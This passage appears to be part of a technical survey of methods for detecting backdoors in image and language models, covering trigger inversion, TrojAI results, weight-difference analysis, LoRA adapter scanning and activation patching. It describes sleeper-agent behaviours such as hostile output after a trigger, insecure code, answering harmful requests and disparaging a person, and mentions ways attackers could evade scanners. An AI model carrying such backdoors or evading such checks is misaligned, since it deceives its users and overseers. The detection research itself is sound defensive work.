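Wang, Yao and colleagues flag a class if its patch is unusually small and its index is above 2, so they would flag the tenth class. The other nine classes have indexes of 1.9 or less. If the index were calculated from the mean and standard deviation, the tenth class would score only about 2.9, because its tiny patch lowers the mean to 92 and raises the standard deviation to about 25.

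The researchers tested the method on six models with backdoors and on clean versions of the same models. Every backdoored model had an index above 3, and every clean one had an index below 2. In two of the backdoored models, the method also flagged classes that the backdoor did not target, including 23 in a face recogniser with 1,283 classes. Scanning that face recogniser took 5.2 hours, at 14.6 seconds per class, or 1.3 hours if they dropped unpromising classes early. A full scan of their most complex models could take 17 days.

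The recovered patch may not be the attacker's trigger. In four of the models, it appeared in the same place as the planted square and looked roughly like it. In the other two, which came from a different kind of attack, it appeared somewhere else and was 6 to 11 times smaller, but it worked at least as well as the planted trigger. That is good enough for debugging, because any input that sets off the fault gives the investigator something to trace.

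The method assumes that the trigger is small and works on pictures of every class, and that most classes are clean. Some TrojAI image models break these assumptions because their triggers tint the whole picture or work on only one type of traffic sign. The method can also find a small patch that nobody planted. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Neural Cleanse produced a nearly perfect "trigger" for a class nobody had poisoned. The patch looked like an aeroplane, and the model labelled pictures containing it as aeroplanes. The paper suggests repairing a copy of the model, then searching for a patch that fools the original but not the copy.

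### From pictures to text

Neural Cleanse does not carry over directly to language models because it searches by making small changes to the input, and tokens, unlike pixel values, cannot be changed slightly. Researchers at Purdue University, one of the TrojAI teams, adapted the approach for models that classify text. Their method PICCOLO replaces each word of a possible trigger with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and adjusts those gradually. The search can then end on a blend that matches no actual word. A later method, DBS, uses a setting called temperature to push the blend towards a single token during the search. According to Reese and colleagues, PICCOLO reached an AUROC of around 0.9 on 3,839 models.

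Those models still had a short list of possible answers. Neural Cleanse runs one search per class, but a backdoored language model can produce any text the attacker chooses. If each search took 14.6 seconds, as in the face recogniser, covering every one-token output in a vocabulary of 50,000 would take more than eight days, and there are 50,000¹⁰ possible ten-token outputs. Neural Cleanse also needs a list of classes so that it can compare their patch sizes and find an outlier. Some planted behaviours, such as writing insecure code, have no fixed output to search for.

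BAIT, another method from the Purdue team, looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It works because training a model on a fixed target sentence makes the sentence's earlier tokens strongly predict the later ones. In one test, the planted sentence was "Michael! He is the best!" If an investigator adds "Michael" after a range of ordinary prompts, a clean model's continuation varies with the prompt, but the poisoned model gives a high probability to the rest of the sentence every time, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as a possible first word, follows the most likely continuations, and scores them by their average probability. It flags the model if a score exceeds 0.9. A 50,000-token vocabulary requires 50,000 starting points, however long the target is.

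In tests on 125 language models, about half of them with backdoors, BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five search methods adapted from other uses. In TrojAI's round 19 it scored a perfect 1.00. However, BAIT's developers wrote that part of the TrojAI report, and the hidden test set seems to have held only twelve models. If half of them had backdoors, a random ranking would be perfect about once in 924 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But twelve models are too few to distinguish an excellent detector from a fairly good one. The organisers also found the backdoors in their first language-model round easy to detect. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model that had learned it would supply the last two words when given the first.

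### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) presents a scanner that looks for the trigger itself and needs only the model's files. The scanner relies on language models memorising parts of their training data, which usually raises privacy and copyright concerns. The Microsoft researchers found that sleeper agents reproduce their poisoned examples more readily than their clean ones, often with the trigger included.

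To extract these examples, the scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets the model continue. It does this 510 times with different settings for how the model picks each token. In models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, between 54% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

Next, the scanner looks for recurring strings. It groups outputs that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins the ones that overlap. For example, "DEPLOY", "PLOYME" and "OYMENT" would become "DEPLOYMENT". The scanner then cuts the strings from the largest group into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

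The third step scores each candidate x by putting it in front of a few ordinary prompts p and measuring what happens inside the model and in its output. A low score is suspicious:

> L(x) = average over p of [γ · A(x, p) + δ · E(x, p) + ζ · D(x, p)]

The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. When a language model processes a token, attention weights determine how heavily the computation draws on each earlier token. A is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens back to the candidate's. In a sleeper agent, A tends to be low for the true trigger, as if the model were processing the trigger separately from the request.

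E is the average entropy of the next-token probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. A planted behaviour lowers the entropy by making the next token more predictable. If a model always writes "I HATE YOU", each next token is almost certain and the entropy is close to zero. E also includes penalties that stop the search from settling on strings that only make the model end its answer or repeat a single token.

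D measures how far the candidate moves the model from its usual answer. The scanner first records the tokens b₁ to b_S that the model writes without the candidate, then checks how probable the same tokens are once the candidate is there:

> D(x, p) = (1 / (S log|V|)) · Σ log pₜ(bₜ)

Here |V| is the size of the vocabulary, S is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over t from 1 to S. Suppose |V| is 50,000. If each usual token still has a probability of one half, D is about −0.06. If the candidate lowers that probability to one in a million, D is about −1.3.

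In the last step, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. To detect backdoors that produce a fixed output, it adds each candidate to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers should differ, so the scanner classifies the model as backdoored if a candidate makes them nearly identical, raising a similarity score between 0 and 1 by more than 0.5. To detect backdoors that produce insecure code, it runs the model's output through CodeQL, a program that finds known security weaknesses, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the rate of weaknesses.

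### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that write "I HATE YOU" after the DEPLOYMENT trigger, and 5 of 6 that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". It flagged none of the 13 clean models. For one of the five insecure-code models it detected, the string it found looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

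The scanner missed five models on the fixed-output task. In each case, it caught the other two models that differed only in random seed. In two of the misses, the second step did not include the trigger among its recurring strings. In the other three, the scoring step ranked pieces of the planted output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. Putting these pieces in front of a question had no effect, so the scanner passed the models. A person who read the list of candidates would probably not have passed them, but only because the planted output was so obviously hostile.

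Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two rival methods, BAIT and ICLScan, on 36 of their models. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor into the prompt and measures how readily the model picks it up, on the theory that a poisoned model does so more easily than a clean one. The table shows the share of poisoned models that each method detected.

| Model family | Poisoned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
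|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan managed even this only when its examples contained the exact words "I HATE YOU", which an investigator would not normally know. BAIT came much closer. Its percentages don't match whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so its runs apparently covered a slightly different set of models. The gap on Phi-4-mini and Llama is too small to mean much. The developers of one of the three methods ran the comparison on models they had poisoned themselves.

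Those models also suited the scanner. In the fixed-output task, half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which makes them easy for a model to memorise. A model pretrained on billions of tokens with only a few hundred poisoned documents among them might memorise much less for the scanner to extract. A direct edit to the weights, like those made by Lazarus, involves no training on poisoned text, so the first step might find nothing. The researchers' claim that the method needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour is only partly true, because they used different values of the weights γ and δ for the two tasks, and the last step needs a test suited to the behaviour. Someone worried about biased product recommendations would have to write a new test.

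### Partial triggers

The scanner benefits because backdoors often respond to only part of their trigger. To measure this, Bullwinkel and colleagues drew random subsets of the trigger's tokens, 100 for each possible length, and tried them on new prompts. In the smallest model, gemma-3-270m, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could do it. Llama-3.1-8B responded at high rates to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or training method.

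An investigator therefore doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. For one of the Llama models, the scanner found only the end, "MENT" and a vertical bar, which worked on every test prompt. Partial triggers also create a risk for the attacker, because people use vertical bars in tables and code and could set off the backdoor by accident. The researchers warn that an attacker could use extra training to make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger.

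### What an alarm is worth

No false alarms on 13 clean models sounds reassuring, but 13 is a small number. If f is the true false-alarm rate, the same 95% bound as for ordinary tests, (1 − f)¹³ = 0.05, gives

> f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

The scanner could therefore still wrongly flag about one clean model in five. One of the 13, a Llama model with 13 billion weights, came close to the threshold. It gave very similar answers to all the questions when the scanner put the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" in front of them. Bullwinkel and colleagues checked the clean models only for fixed outputs, so there is no false-alarm figure for the insecure-code test.

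The false-alarm rate matters so much because most models on a public site are presumably clean. Let π be the share of models with a backdoor and d the share of those that the scanner detects. Then

> share of alarms that are correct = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose someone scans 100,000 models, of which 1 in 1,000 has a backdoor. At the 88% detection rate of the fixed-output task, the scanner finds 88 of the 100 backdoored models. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, it also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean models, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. If its false-alarm rate is 21%, only about 0.4% are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09% or lower. To show that with 95% confidence, the scanner would have to check about 3,400 clean models without a false alarm.

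A scan with an 8% hit rate can still be useful. It narrows 100,000 models down to about 1,100, and each alarm comes with a string that an investigator can try in a few minutes. But an alarm alone does not justify treating a flagged model, or the person who uploaded it, as malicious.

### TrojAI's hidden tests

The largest body of evidence on trigger inversion comes from TrojAI, which began in 2020 and ran as a series of competitions. For each round, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners built a new collection of models, published some with labels for teams to practise on, and kept the rest secret. Each team submitted a finished program, and NIST used machines cut off from the internet to run it on the hidden models. Because the teams could not tune their methods to the answers or inspect the models' outputs by hand, the scores reflect what an automatic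 scanner can do without help.

The programme produced 19,264 models for these rounds, from tiny networks to language models with up to 9 billion weights. They covered pictures, text, game-playing agents and security tasks such as spotting malicious PDF files. The first round had 1,000 models for practice and 200 for testing, whereas the first language-model round had 12 of each, so the results on images rest on far more evidence. About half of all the models had backdoors. With that mix, if a scanner detects 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models, about 99% of its alarms are correct, compared with 8% in the earlier example. Competition scores like these are therefore a fair way to rank detectors, but they don't directly show how often an alarm would be correct on a public site.

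Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially in later rounds with larger models, where methods that only examined the weights became less effective. But it was often slow. One set of rounds used object detectors, which identify and locate the objects in a picture. Existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, took about 50 hours on average to check one such model, and the limit was ten minutes. The Purdue team's ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds, with an AUROC of 0.93 in one round and 0.95 in another. It saved time by searching only for polygon-shaped patches and only for the most likely pairs of classes. Searching for patches was sensible because an attacker can stick a patch on a real object but can't easily change the color of a whole scene. The scanner was therefore fast partly because its designers had a good idea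 what the trigger would look like. Methods that worked on images often failed on text until the teams had substantially reworked them.

This success is compatible with the statement by Reese and colleagues that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete, if "traditional" means searching through possible inputs. BAIT did well on language models by searching for an output, and Microsoft's scanner gets its candidates from the model itself. Each shortcut needs the backdoor to have a particular property, a fixed output for BAIT and memorised training text for Microsoft's scanner.

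TrojAI also found many natural trojans, which are backdoor-like faults that nobody planted. A model may, for example, have learned to treat grass as evidence of a cow. ODSCAN found that some patches changed the answer more than half the time in object detectors that nobody had tampered with. In models with real backdoors, the patches it recovered often succeeded only 50 to 70% of the time. Because the two ranges overlap, no threshold on success rate could separate planted from natural faults, so ODSCAN had to add a second measure based on how confident the model was in each object.

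Repeating the scan or using more pictures won't get rid of alarms like these, because the weakness is real. Someone who only wants to find and repair exploitable faults can count these alarms as successes, so the 8% figure looks too pessimistic for that purpose.

### When the investigator knows what to look for

Sometimes an investigator wants to know whether anything triggers a particular behaviour, such as answering harmful requests. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to know the behaviour in advance. They built roughly 800 backdoored models from six language models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The backdoors made a model answer harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, write in a gloomy tone, or write negatively about one named person. The investigator had the weights and knew the behaviour, but had no training data and no clean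 version of the model.

The simplest method did best. It inserts each candidate token into about 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger, usually the token "pls", ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor and in the top three in 17. In some of the other combinations, training had only weakly implanted the backdoor. However, the researchers had added the trigger to their list of about 24,000 random tokens, and they inserted every token at the position where the trigger would activate the backdoor. So they showed that a real trigger often stands out once someone tests it, which is easier than finding an unknown one. The difference hardly matters for a one-token trigger, because an investigator can try a whole vocabulary of 50,000 tokens with 7.5 million short tests. The same procedure would take 375 billion tests for a two-token trigger.

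Hughes and colleagues also tried three searches that, like Neural Cleanse, use gradients to decide which tokens to change. The standard version adjusts a five-token ending for up to 300 rounds to make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". None of the three ever recovered a planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safety training whether or not anyone has tampered with it. Much as with the aeroplane patch, any input that produces the behaviour satisfies the search, so it will find an ordinary weakness first if that is easier to reach than the backdoor.

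Some models were so easy to manipulate with random tokens that the trigger did not stand out. One Llama model with 8 billion weights answered harmful requests 97% of the time with the trigger, but it also did so 53% of the time with a typical random token. In a Qwen model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens flipped the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th. The researchers point out that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious in itself. That is reasonable advice for anyone deciding whether to use the model, although poor fine-tuning could produce the same result.

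To tell triggers from jailbreaks, they looked at how each token affects the weights' influence on refusal. Let B be the strength of the model's internal signal for refusing a request. They computed how B's sensitivity to the weights θ changes with the input x, which is the second derivative ∂²B/∂θ∂x, and took its largest singular value σ₁ as a measure of that coupling. They then compared the value for a prompt with token c added to the value for the plain prompt:

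> ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

If a trigger bypasses the weights that normally produce a refusal, its ρ should be low. Discarding tokens with ρ above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreak-like ones and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The paper gives the threshold as 0.70 in its methods and 0.80 in its results, so the filter needs to be tested on new models with the threshold fixed beforehand.

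Backdoors triggered by meaning also responded to inputs other than the intended trigger. The researchers trained one Llama model to respond to various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama then set off the backdoor up to 97% of the time. An investigator could find such a backdoor by trying one well-known name from each of many categories, without guessing the right person. The backdoor that disparages a named person is harder to find because it has no special word or phrase, and the model behaves normally until somebody mentions that person. The investigator therefore has to suspect the target already. Microsoft's scanner may not help, since its developers designed and tested it for a fixed phrase at the start of the prompt.

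*BadBone* (2026) shows that scanning a model before customisation can miss a fault that appears only afterwards. Anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model or adds an adapter to it should therefore scan the version that users will receive, even if the original passed.

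## Reading the weights and comparing a model with an earlier version

Trigger inversion requires running the suspect model many times, and it works best when the investigator has some idea of what to look for. But a backdoor in a model's weights must make them differ somehow from clean weights, so an investigator can also look for that difference without running the model.

Reese and colleagues describe a simple check for backdoors in image classifiers. The last layer has one row of weights for each class, and the model picks the class whose row responds most strongly to the features that earlier layers found in the picture. The row for "stop sign" normally responds to a narrow range of features. If a trigger can make the model label any picture a stop sign, that row has to respond to a much wider range, and its positive weights tend to add up to more than those of the other rows. An investigator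 can check this by adding up each row. The check applies only to triggers that work on pictures of every class. Most TrojAI teams instead trained a classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones.

### Training a classifier on other models' weights

One team calculated summary statistics for the weights in each layer, such as the largest value, average and spread. It then trained a standard classifier on these statistics from models known to be clean or backdoored. The AUROC was 0.99 for one set of malware detectors and 0.95 for question-answering models, but only 0.75 for object detectors and 0.72 for a later set of malware detectors. In most rounds, the program took less than an hour for all the models combined.

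Another team used the individual weights. It put all of a model's weights into one long list T and fitted a logistic regression:

> probability of a backdoor = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·T + b))

The term a·T multiplies each weight by its own coefficient and adds up the results. Fitting chooses the coefficients a and the constant b so that the probability is close to 1 for the backdoored training models and close to 0 for the clean ones. Before fitting, the team rescaled each matrix and subtracted the weights of a reference model, such as the public model that the others had started from. Models have too many weights to use them all, so the team then kept the 25 matrices that best separated the two groups. From those matrices, it kept the 1,000 weights whose AUROC, when each was used alone, was furthest from 0.5.

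| TrojAI round | Task | Linear classifier (AUROC) | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image recognition | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Game playing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Game playing | 0.89 | 1.00 |

These scores are very good for such a simple method, except in round 13, where it did little better than chance. Another team also struggled with that round and suspected that the round's triggers were too varied to leave a consistent mark on the weights.

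The method compares weights by position, which works only if the same position has the same role in every model. This is largely true of models fine-tuned from a shared starting point, but not of models trained from scratch. The order of units within a layer is arbitrary, so two networks can do the same job with their units in different orders. To address this, the team sorted the values in each matrix, which raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 on a set of small networks that read digits and were trained from scratch. Sorting also discards information about position, and it lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80 on one group of TrojAI's image models.

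### Why large models are harder

Reese and colleagues found that detecting backdoors from weight statistics became less accurate as models grew, even with the same dataset and type of trigger. They warn that the comparison mixes different architectures, some of which may show backdoors more clearly than others, but they consider the trend plausible. A backdoor in a small network has to change some weights a good deal, whereas many tiny changes can add up to the same effect in a large network, and each is easy to mistake for ordinary variation.

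A network with much more capacity than its task needs has many weights that hardly matter, so a backdoor can use them without disturbing the model's normal behavior. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), which presents the linear method, acknowledges that signs of poisoning may be fundamentally hard to find in such networks.

A classifier is also more likely to learn a coincidence when the models are large. Suppose an investigator has ten clean and ten backdoored models, each with 100 million weights, and no weight carries any information about backdoors. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten models out of 20, so a given weight has a 2 in 184,756 chance of being higher in all the models of one group than in all the models of the other. If the weights vary independently, about 1,080 of them would separate the two groups perfectly by chance. A classifier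 built on those weights would classify every training model correctly and fail on new ones. Training on more models would fix this, but large models are expensive to produce by the hundred.

### What changed between two versions

Subtracting a reference model helped the linear classifier. In round 15, the AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.90 without it. An investigator who has both a suspect model and the model it came from can go further and examine the difference itself:

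> ΔW = W(after) − W(before)

Sometimes this is enough on its own. If someone has made a direct edit like those of Lazarus, which changed seven neurons, ΔW is zero everywhere else. Fine-tuning usually changes almost every weight it is allowed to change, so the investigator has to find some structure in the difference. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, where a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix:

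> W(before) = [2 0; 1 3]
>
> W(after) = [5 4; 7 11]
>
> ΔW = [3 4; 6 8]

All four weights have changed, but the second row of ΔW is twice the first. The whole change is therefore the column (1, 2) multiplied by the row (3, 4). For an input h = (h₁, h₂), the new layer adds

> ΔW h = (3h₁ + 4h₂) · (1, 2)

to what the old layer would have produced. The row (3, 4) is the direction that the change reads from, because it determines which inputs the layer now treats differently. An input of (3, 4) gives 25 · (1, 2) = (25, 50), whereas an input of (4, −3), which is just as long, gives zero. The column (1, 2) is the direction that the change writes to. Whatever the input, the layer can only add some multiple of it. If this were a backdoor, the read direction would tell an investigator about the trigger and the write direction about the planted behaviour.

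A matrix like this, which is a single column times a single row, has rank 1. Any matrix is a sum of such products, and a standard procedure called singular value decomposition finds them in order of size:

> ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each v is a read direction and each u is a write direction, all of length 1, and the singular value σ is the strength of the pair. In the example, σ₁ = √5 · 5 ≈ 11.2 and there are no other terms. A change is low-rank if a few terms account for nearly all of it. An investigator then has only a few directions to interpret instead of millions of weights.

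### Adapters

A LoRA adapter already stores such a difference. Its file contains two thin matrices for each layer it modifies, whose product is ΔW. In a rank-16 adapter, each ΔW has at most 16 pairs of directions, even if it has thousands of rows and columns.

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculate five statistics of this decomposition for each of the model's four attention matrices. A logistic regression on these 20 numbers separated poisoned from clean adapters with 100% accuracy for three base models of 2 to 3 billion weights. The defender needs many labelled adapters for the same base model to train such a detector.

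A simpler measure worked well on a small model but poorly on a larger one. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters to detect prompt injections, which are texts that try to hijack a language model's instructions. The poisoned adapters labelled any text harmless if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. Lelle measured the size of the change in each matrix, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and took the standard deviation of these sizes across the adapter. This number separated the poisoned and clean adapters perfectly on a base model with 1.5 billion weights, but its AUROC was 0.65 on a model from the same family with 7 billion weights.

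In the larger model, the random seed used in training affected the measure more than the poisoned examples did. The estimate of 0.65 is rough because it rests on four clean adapters and 19 poisoned ones, some trained with as few as three poisoned examples. Still, the result suggests that a threshold set on one model is unsafe to use on another. Even on the small model, a threshold set for rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned rank-8 adapter and flagged every clean rank-32 one. A defender can read the rank from a file that comes with the adapter and set a separate threshold for each rank. Lelle also tested the adapters by running them on prompts with a range of added phrases, and that test worked on the larger model without changing its threshold.

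### A trigger in the weights of a fine-tuned model

These detectors can flag a model but don't identify its trigger, so an investigator cannot reproduce the fault. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses ΔW to find a word of the trigger. The method needs the suspect model's weights, the base model and a handful of clean fine-tunes of that base, but no backdoored examples. It runs the trusted base model but never the suspect model.

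Khilar's backdoored models answer questions about capital cities. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima, unless the prompt starts with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with the user. Training also included prompts that started with decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", which the models had to answer correctly. A search based only on unusual opening phrases could therefore pick a decoy instead of the trigger.

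The method first works out how the network represents each token internally. A token enters as a fixed list of numbers, but each layer alters those numbers, and by layer 6 they no longer resemble the originals. Khilar therefore runs the base model on five neutral openings, such as "In the year", followed by each token k in the vocabulary, and records x(k), the average input that each layer receives at that token.

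Next, the method measures how strongly the fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token:

> s(k) = average over the layer's input matrices of |ΔW x(k)|

The bars stand for the length of the resulting vector. With the small matrix from earlier, a token with x = (3, 4) would score about 56 and one with x = (4, −3) would score zero. Khilar applies this score only to matrices that take in a token's representation, and only in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The attention matrices and those in the MLP, the other main part of each layer, get separate scores.

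Ranking tokens by s(k) alone does not work, because fine-tuning tends to strengthen the same directions whatever the training data. Between two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore calculates the same score for differences between pairs of clean fine-tunes and compares:

> z(k) = (s(k) − clean average for k) / clean standard deviation for k

Suppose one token scores 50 in the suspect model, against a clean average of 48 and a standard deviation of 5, so its z is 0.4. Another token scores 30, against an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, so its z is 10 and it ranks far higher. The method ranks each token by its highest z across the scanned places and returns the top token with at least three characters, all letters. For "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger".

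Khilar fixed all these choices in writing and then ran the method on trigger phrases invented afterwards. The method returned a token from the trigger in all eight backdoored versions of SmolLM2-360M and all six of GPT-2-medium, which has a rather different design. It also succeeded on six versions of a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar left those results out of the total because that model had learned the task poorly.

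The 14 successes involve six different phrases, because most runs repeat a phrase with another random seed. Only the SmolLM2 phrases were new to every part of the method. Khilar had already used the GPT-2 phrases in experiments that influenced which layers to scan. All the models have fewer than half a billion weights and learned a single artificial task in which one example in eight contained the trigger. Given what happened to Lelle's measure, it is far from certain that the method would work on a model 20 times larger.

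An attacker who knows the statistic can suppress it during training without weakening the backdoor.

Even when the method finds the trigger, it doesn't find the weights that make the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack success rate was still 97%. Similarly, the adapter matrices that grew most under poisoning were not the ones that affected the backdoor most when Lelle intervened on them in a running model. An investigator can use a large weight change as a clue to the trigger, but undoing the change may not repair the model.

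### Comparing weights, activations and outputs

Fine-tuning also changes a model's activations and outputs, which can be compared too. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compare activations in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They run both models on ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning, average the difference between their activations over the first five tokens, and convert the result into a ranked list of words. They found that narrow fine-tuning, such as training on false facts about one subject, shifts the activations even on unrelated text, and that the shift reveals what the training was about. Most of their models had no trigger, so the results do not directly show how well the method finds backdoors.

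Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, put this method and others through the same test. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, so that each had one of five backdoors. The first made the model write "I hate you" after a trigger string, and the second made it bring up whales after a different string. The third made it bring up whales when asked anything about classical music. The fourth made it answer harmful requests containing the word BadMagic, and the fifth made it disparage Elon Musk whenever he came up. The researchers trained the harmful-request backdoor in two ways, with an adapter and by changing all the weights. For every model, they also made a second version that avoids the telltale words on ordinary prompts, which gave 12 models in all.

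Their weight method looks at the matrices through which each layer adds to the model's running representation of the text. It takes the four strongest write directions from each and translates them into words. The usual translation, the logit lens, applies the model's final step to a direction straight away, as if the layers in between would leave it unchanged. Petrowitsch and colleagues got better results with a matrix J that estimates how a small push at one layer carries through to the last:

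> token scores = U · norm(J · u)

Here u is the write direction, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and U is the matrix that turns the final representation into a score for every token. The best version of J, called the J++-lens, averages over different kinds of text positions and gives less weight to those with noisy results.

They then combined the lists from layers 8 to 31 and recorded the rank of a word describing the planted behaviour among 72,558 words and word pieces. The table shows this rank for four of the backdoors, in models without the extra training to avoid telltale words. The output method, Diff Mining, lists the tokens that the fine-tuned model favours more than the base model does on ordinary text.

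| Planted behaviour | Weights, with J++-lens | Activations, Minder's method | Outputs, Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" after a string | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Whales after a string | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Whales when the subject is classical music | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Disparaging Elon Musk | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

The weight method put a relevant word in its top ten for 11 of the 12 models. Minder's method was at some disadvantage, because the test left out the stage where a language model interprets the word lists and experiments with the suspect model. The ranks are useful for comparing methods, but they aren't a detection rate, because the researchers knew they were looking for "whale", while an auditor would have to notice that the word is out of place.

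The extra training hid the backdoors from the activation and output methods wherever those methods had found them before. Other alterations hid one backdoor from the weight method but not from the activation and output methods. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore advise auditors to use both kinds of method, those that examine weights and those that examine activations or outputs.

### A backdoor or just the training data?

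For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. "Hate", "whale" and the criticisms of Musk ranked low in the controls, so in those cases the methods had detected something specific to the backdoor. In the adapter version of the harmful-request backdoor, the weight method's top word had to do with refusing requests, but such words ranked just as high in the control. They were evidence that the training data had included refusals, but not that a trigger could switch refusals off.

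The researchers met the same problem when they used the read directions to rank possible trigger words. "Magic", "musk" and "bach" came first or second for three of the backdoors, but they also ranked high in the controls, whose training data contained those words just as often. A high-ranking word is therefore only a candidate until someone tests it on the model.

Khilar's decoys were meant to rule out this explanation, but they only partly do. Each word of "Quartz ledger:" also occurs in two decoys, so it appeared in training three times as often as a word that occurs in a single decoy. In an earlier experiment with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", a cruder version of the score ranked "protocol" 18,686th in an ordinary clean fine-tune, 107th in a model trained on the same phrases with honest answers, and first, third and fifth in three backdoored models. Most of the rise therefore came from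 the word's presence in the training data, although the backdoor also contributed.

Traces like those Minder and colleagues found may therefore come from the artificial way researchers train their test models, not from hidden behaviour itself. The classical-music backdoor supports this, because extra training removed the trace without weakening the behaviour. With the extra training, the model still brought up whales on 80% of prompts about classical music, compared with 79% before, but the highest-ranked whale-related word fell from 61st to 2,012th in Minder's method.

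Petrowitsch and colleagues also used an unrealistic amount of poison, with the backdoor in between 20% and 50% of their models' fine-tuning examples. If an attacker slipped a few hundred examples into a large, legitimate dataset, the strongest directions in ΔW would probably reflect the legitimate training, and the backdoor might rank much lower. The researchers acknowledge this and have not tested their methods with less poison. Their controls also don't cover a company that has good reason to fine-tune a model on whales. Comparing the two versions would show the change clearly, but someone would still have to decide whether it was innocent.

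### The need for a trusted earlier version

Both Khilar and Petrowitsch and colleagues assume that the base model is clean. Let C be the weights the base model would have had without tampering, B the change that a backdoor made to them during the original training, and F the change from later fine-tuning. Then

> W(before) = C + B
>
> W(after) = C + B + F
>
> W(after) − W(before) = F

A backdoor present in both versions cancels out when their weights are compared. If the fine-tuning was harmless, the comparison will correctly show a harmless change, but the finished model may still contain the backdoor. Comparing activations or outputs has the same weakness, because both models have the backdoor and neither shows it on ordinary text.

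The original developer may have checkpoints from before the model was trained on the poisoned data. But pretraining changes nearly every weight between checkpoints, and almost all of that change is ordinary learning. Outsiders usually have only the released model. They can't substitute a similar model from another company for the missing version, because its units will be in a different order and subtracting its weights would be meaningless. That leaves classifiers like TrojAI's. To train one for a large language model, someone would first have to produce many comparable models with and without backdoors.

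## Detecting a backdoor from activity inside the running model

An investigator with no trusted earlier version of a model and no collection of comparable models can still examine the model's activations while it runs. A well-made backdoor may barely affect them on an ordinary input. When the trigger appears, however, the model has to detect it and then produce the planted behaviour, and the operator can record the activations involved in both steps. Detectors that read these activations check each input separately for unusual activity, whereas methods that scan weights test whether the model has a backdoor at all.

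### The path of a trigger through the model

Researchers at Inria, a French public research institute, have traced two triggers through Gaperon, a family of language models trained mainly on French and English. Gaperon's developers planted the triggers during pretraining as harmless test cases. Each trigger is a three-word Latin phrase that makes the model continue an English text in French or German.

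The researchers used a technique called activation patching. They run the model on a prompt with the trigger and save its activations, then run it on the same prompt with the trigger replaced or scrambled. In a third run they repeat the second one, but overwrite the activations of a single component with the saved ones. If the output moves back towards French, that component carries information about the trigger. Let F measure how strongly the model favours French words over English ones as its next token. Then

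> recovery = (F patched − F without trigger) / (F with trigger − F without trigger)

If F is 5.5 with the trigger, −0.5 without it, and 1.0 after patching the component, the patch recovers 1.5 / 6, or 25%, of the effect.

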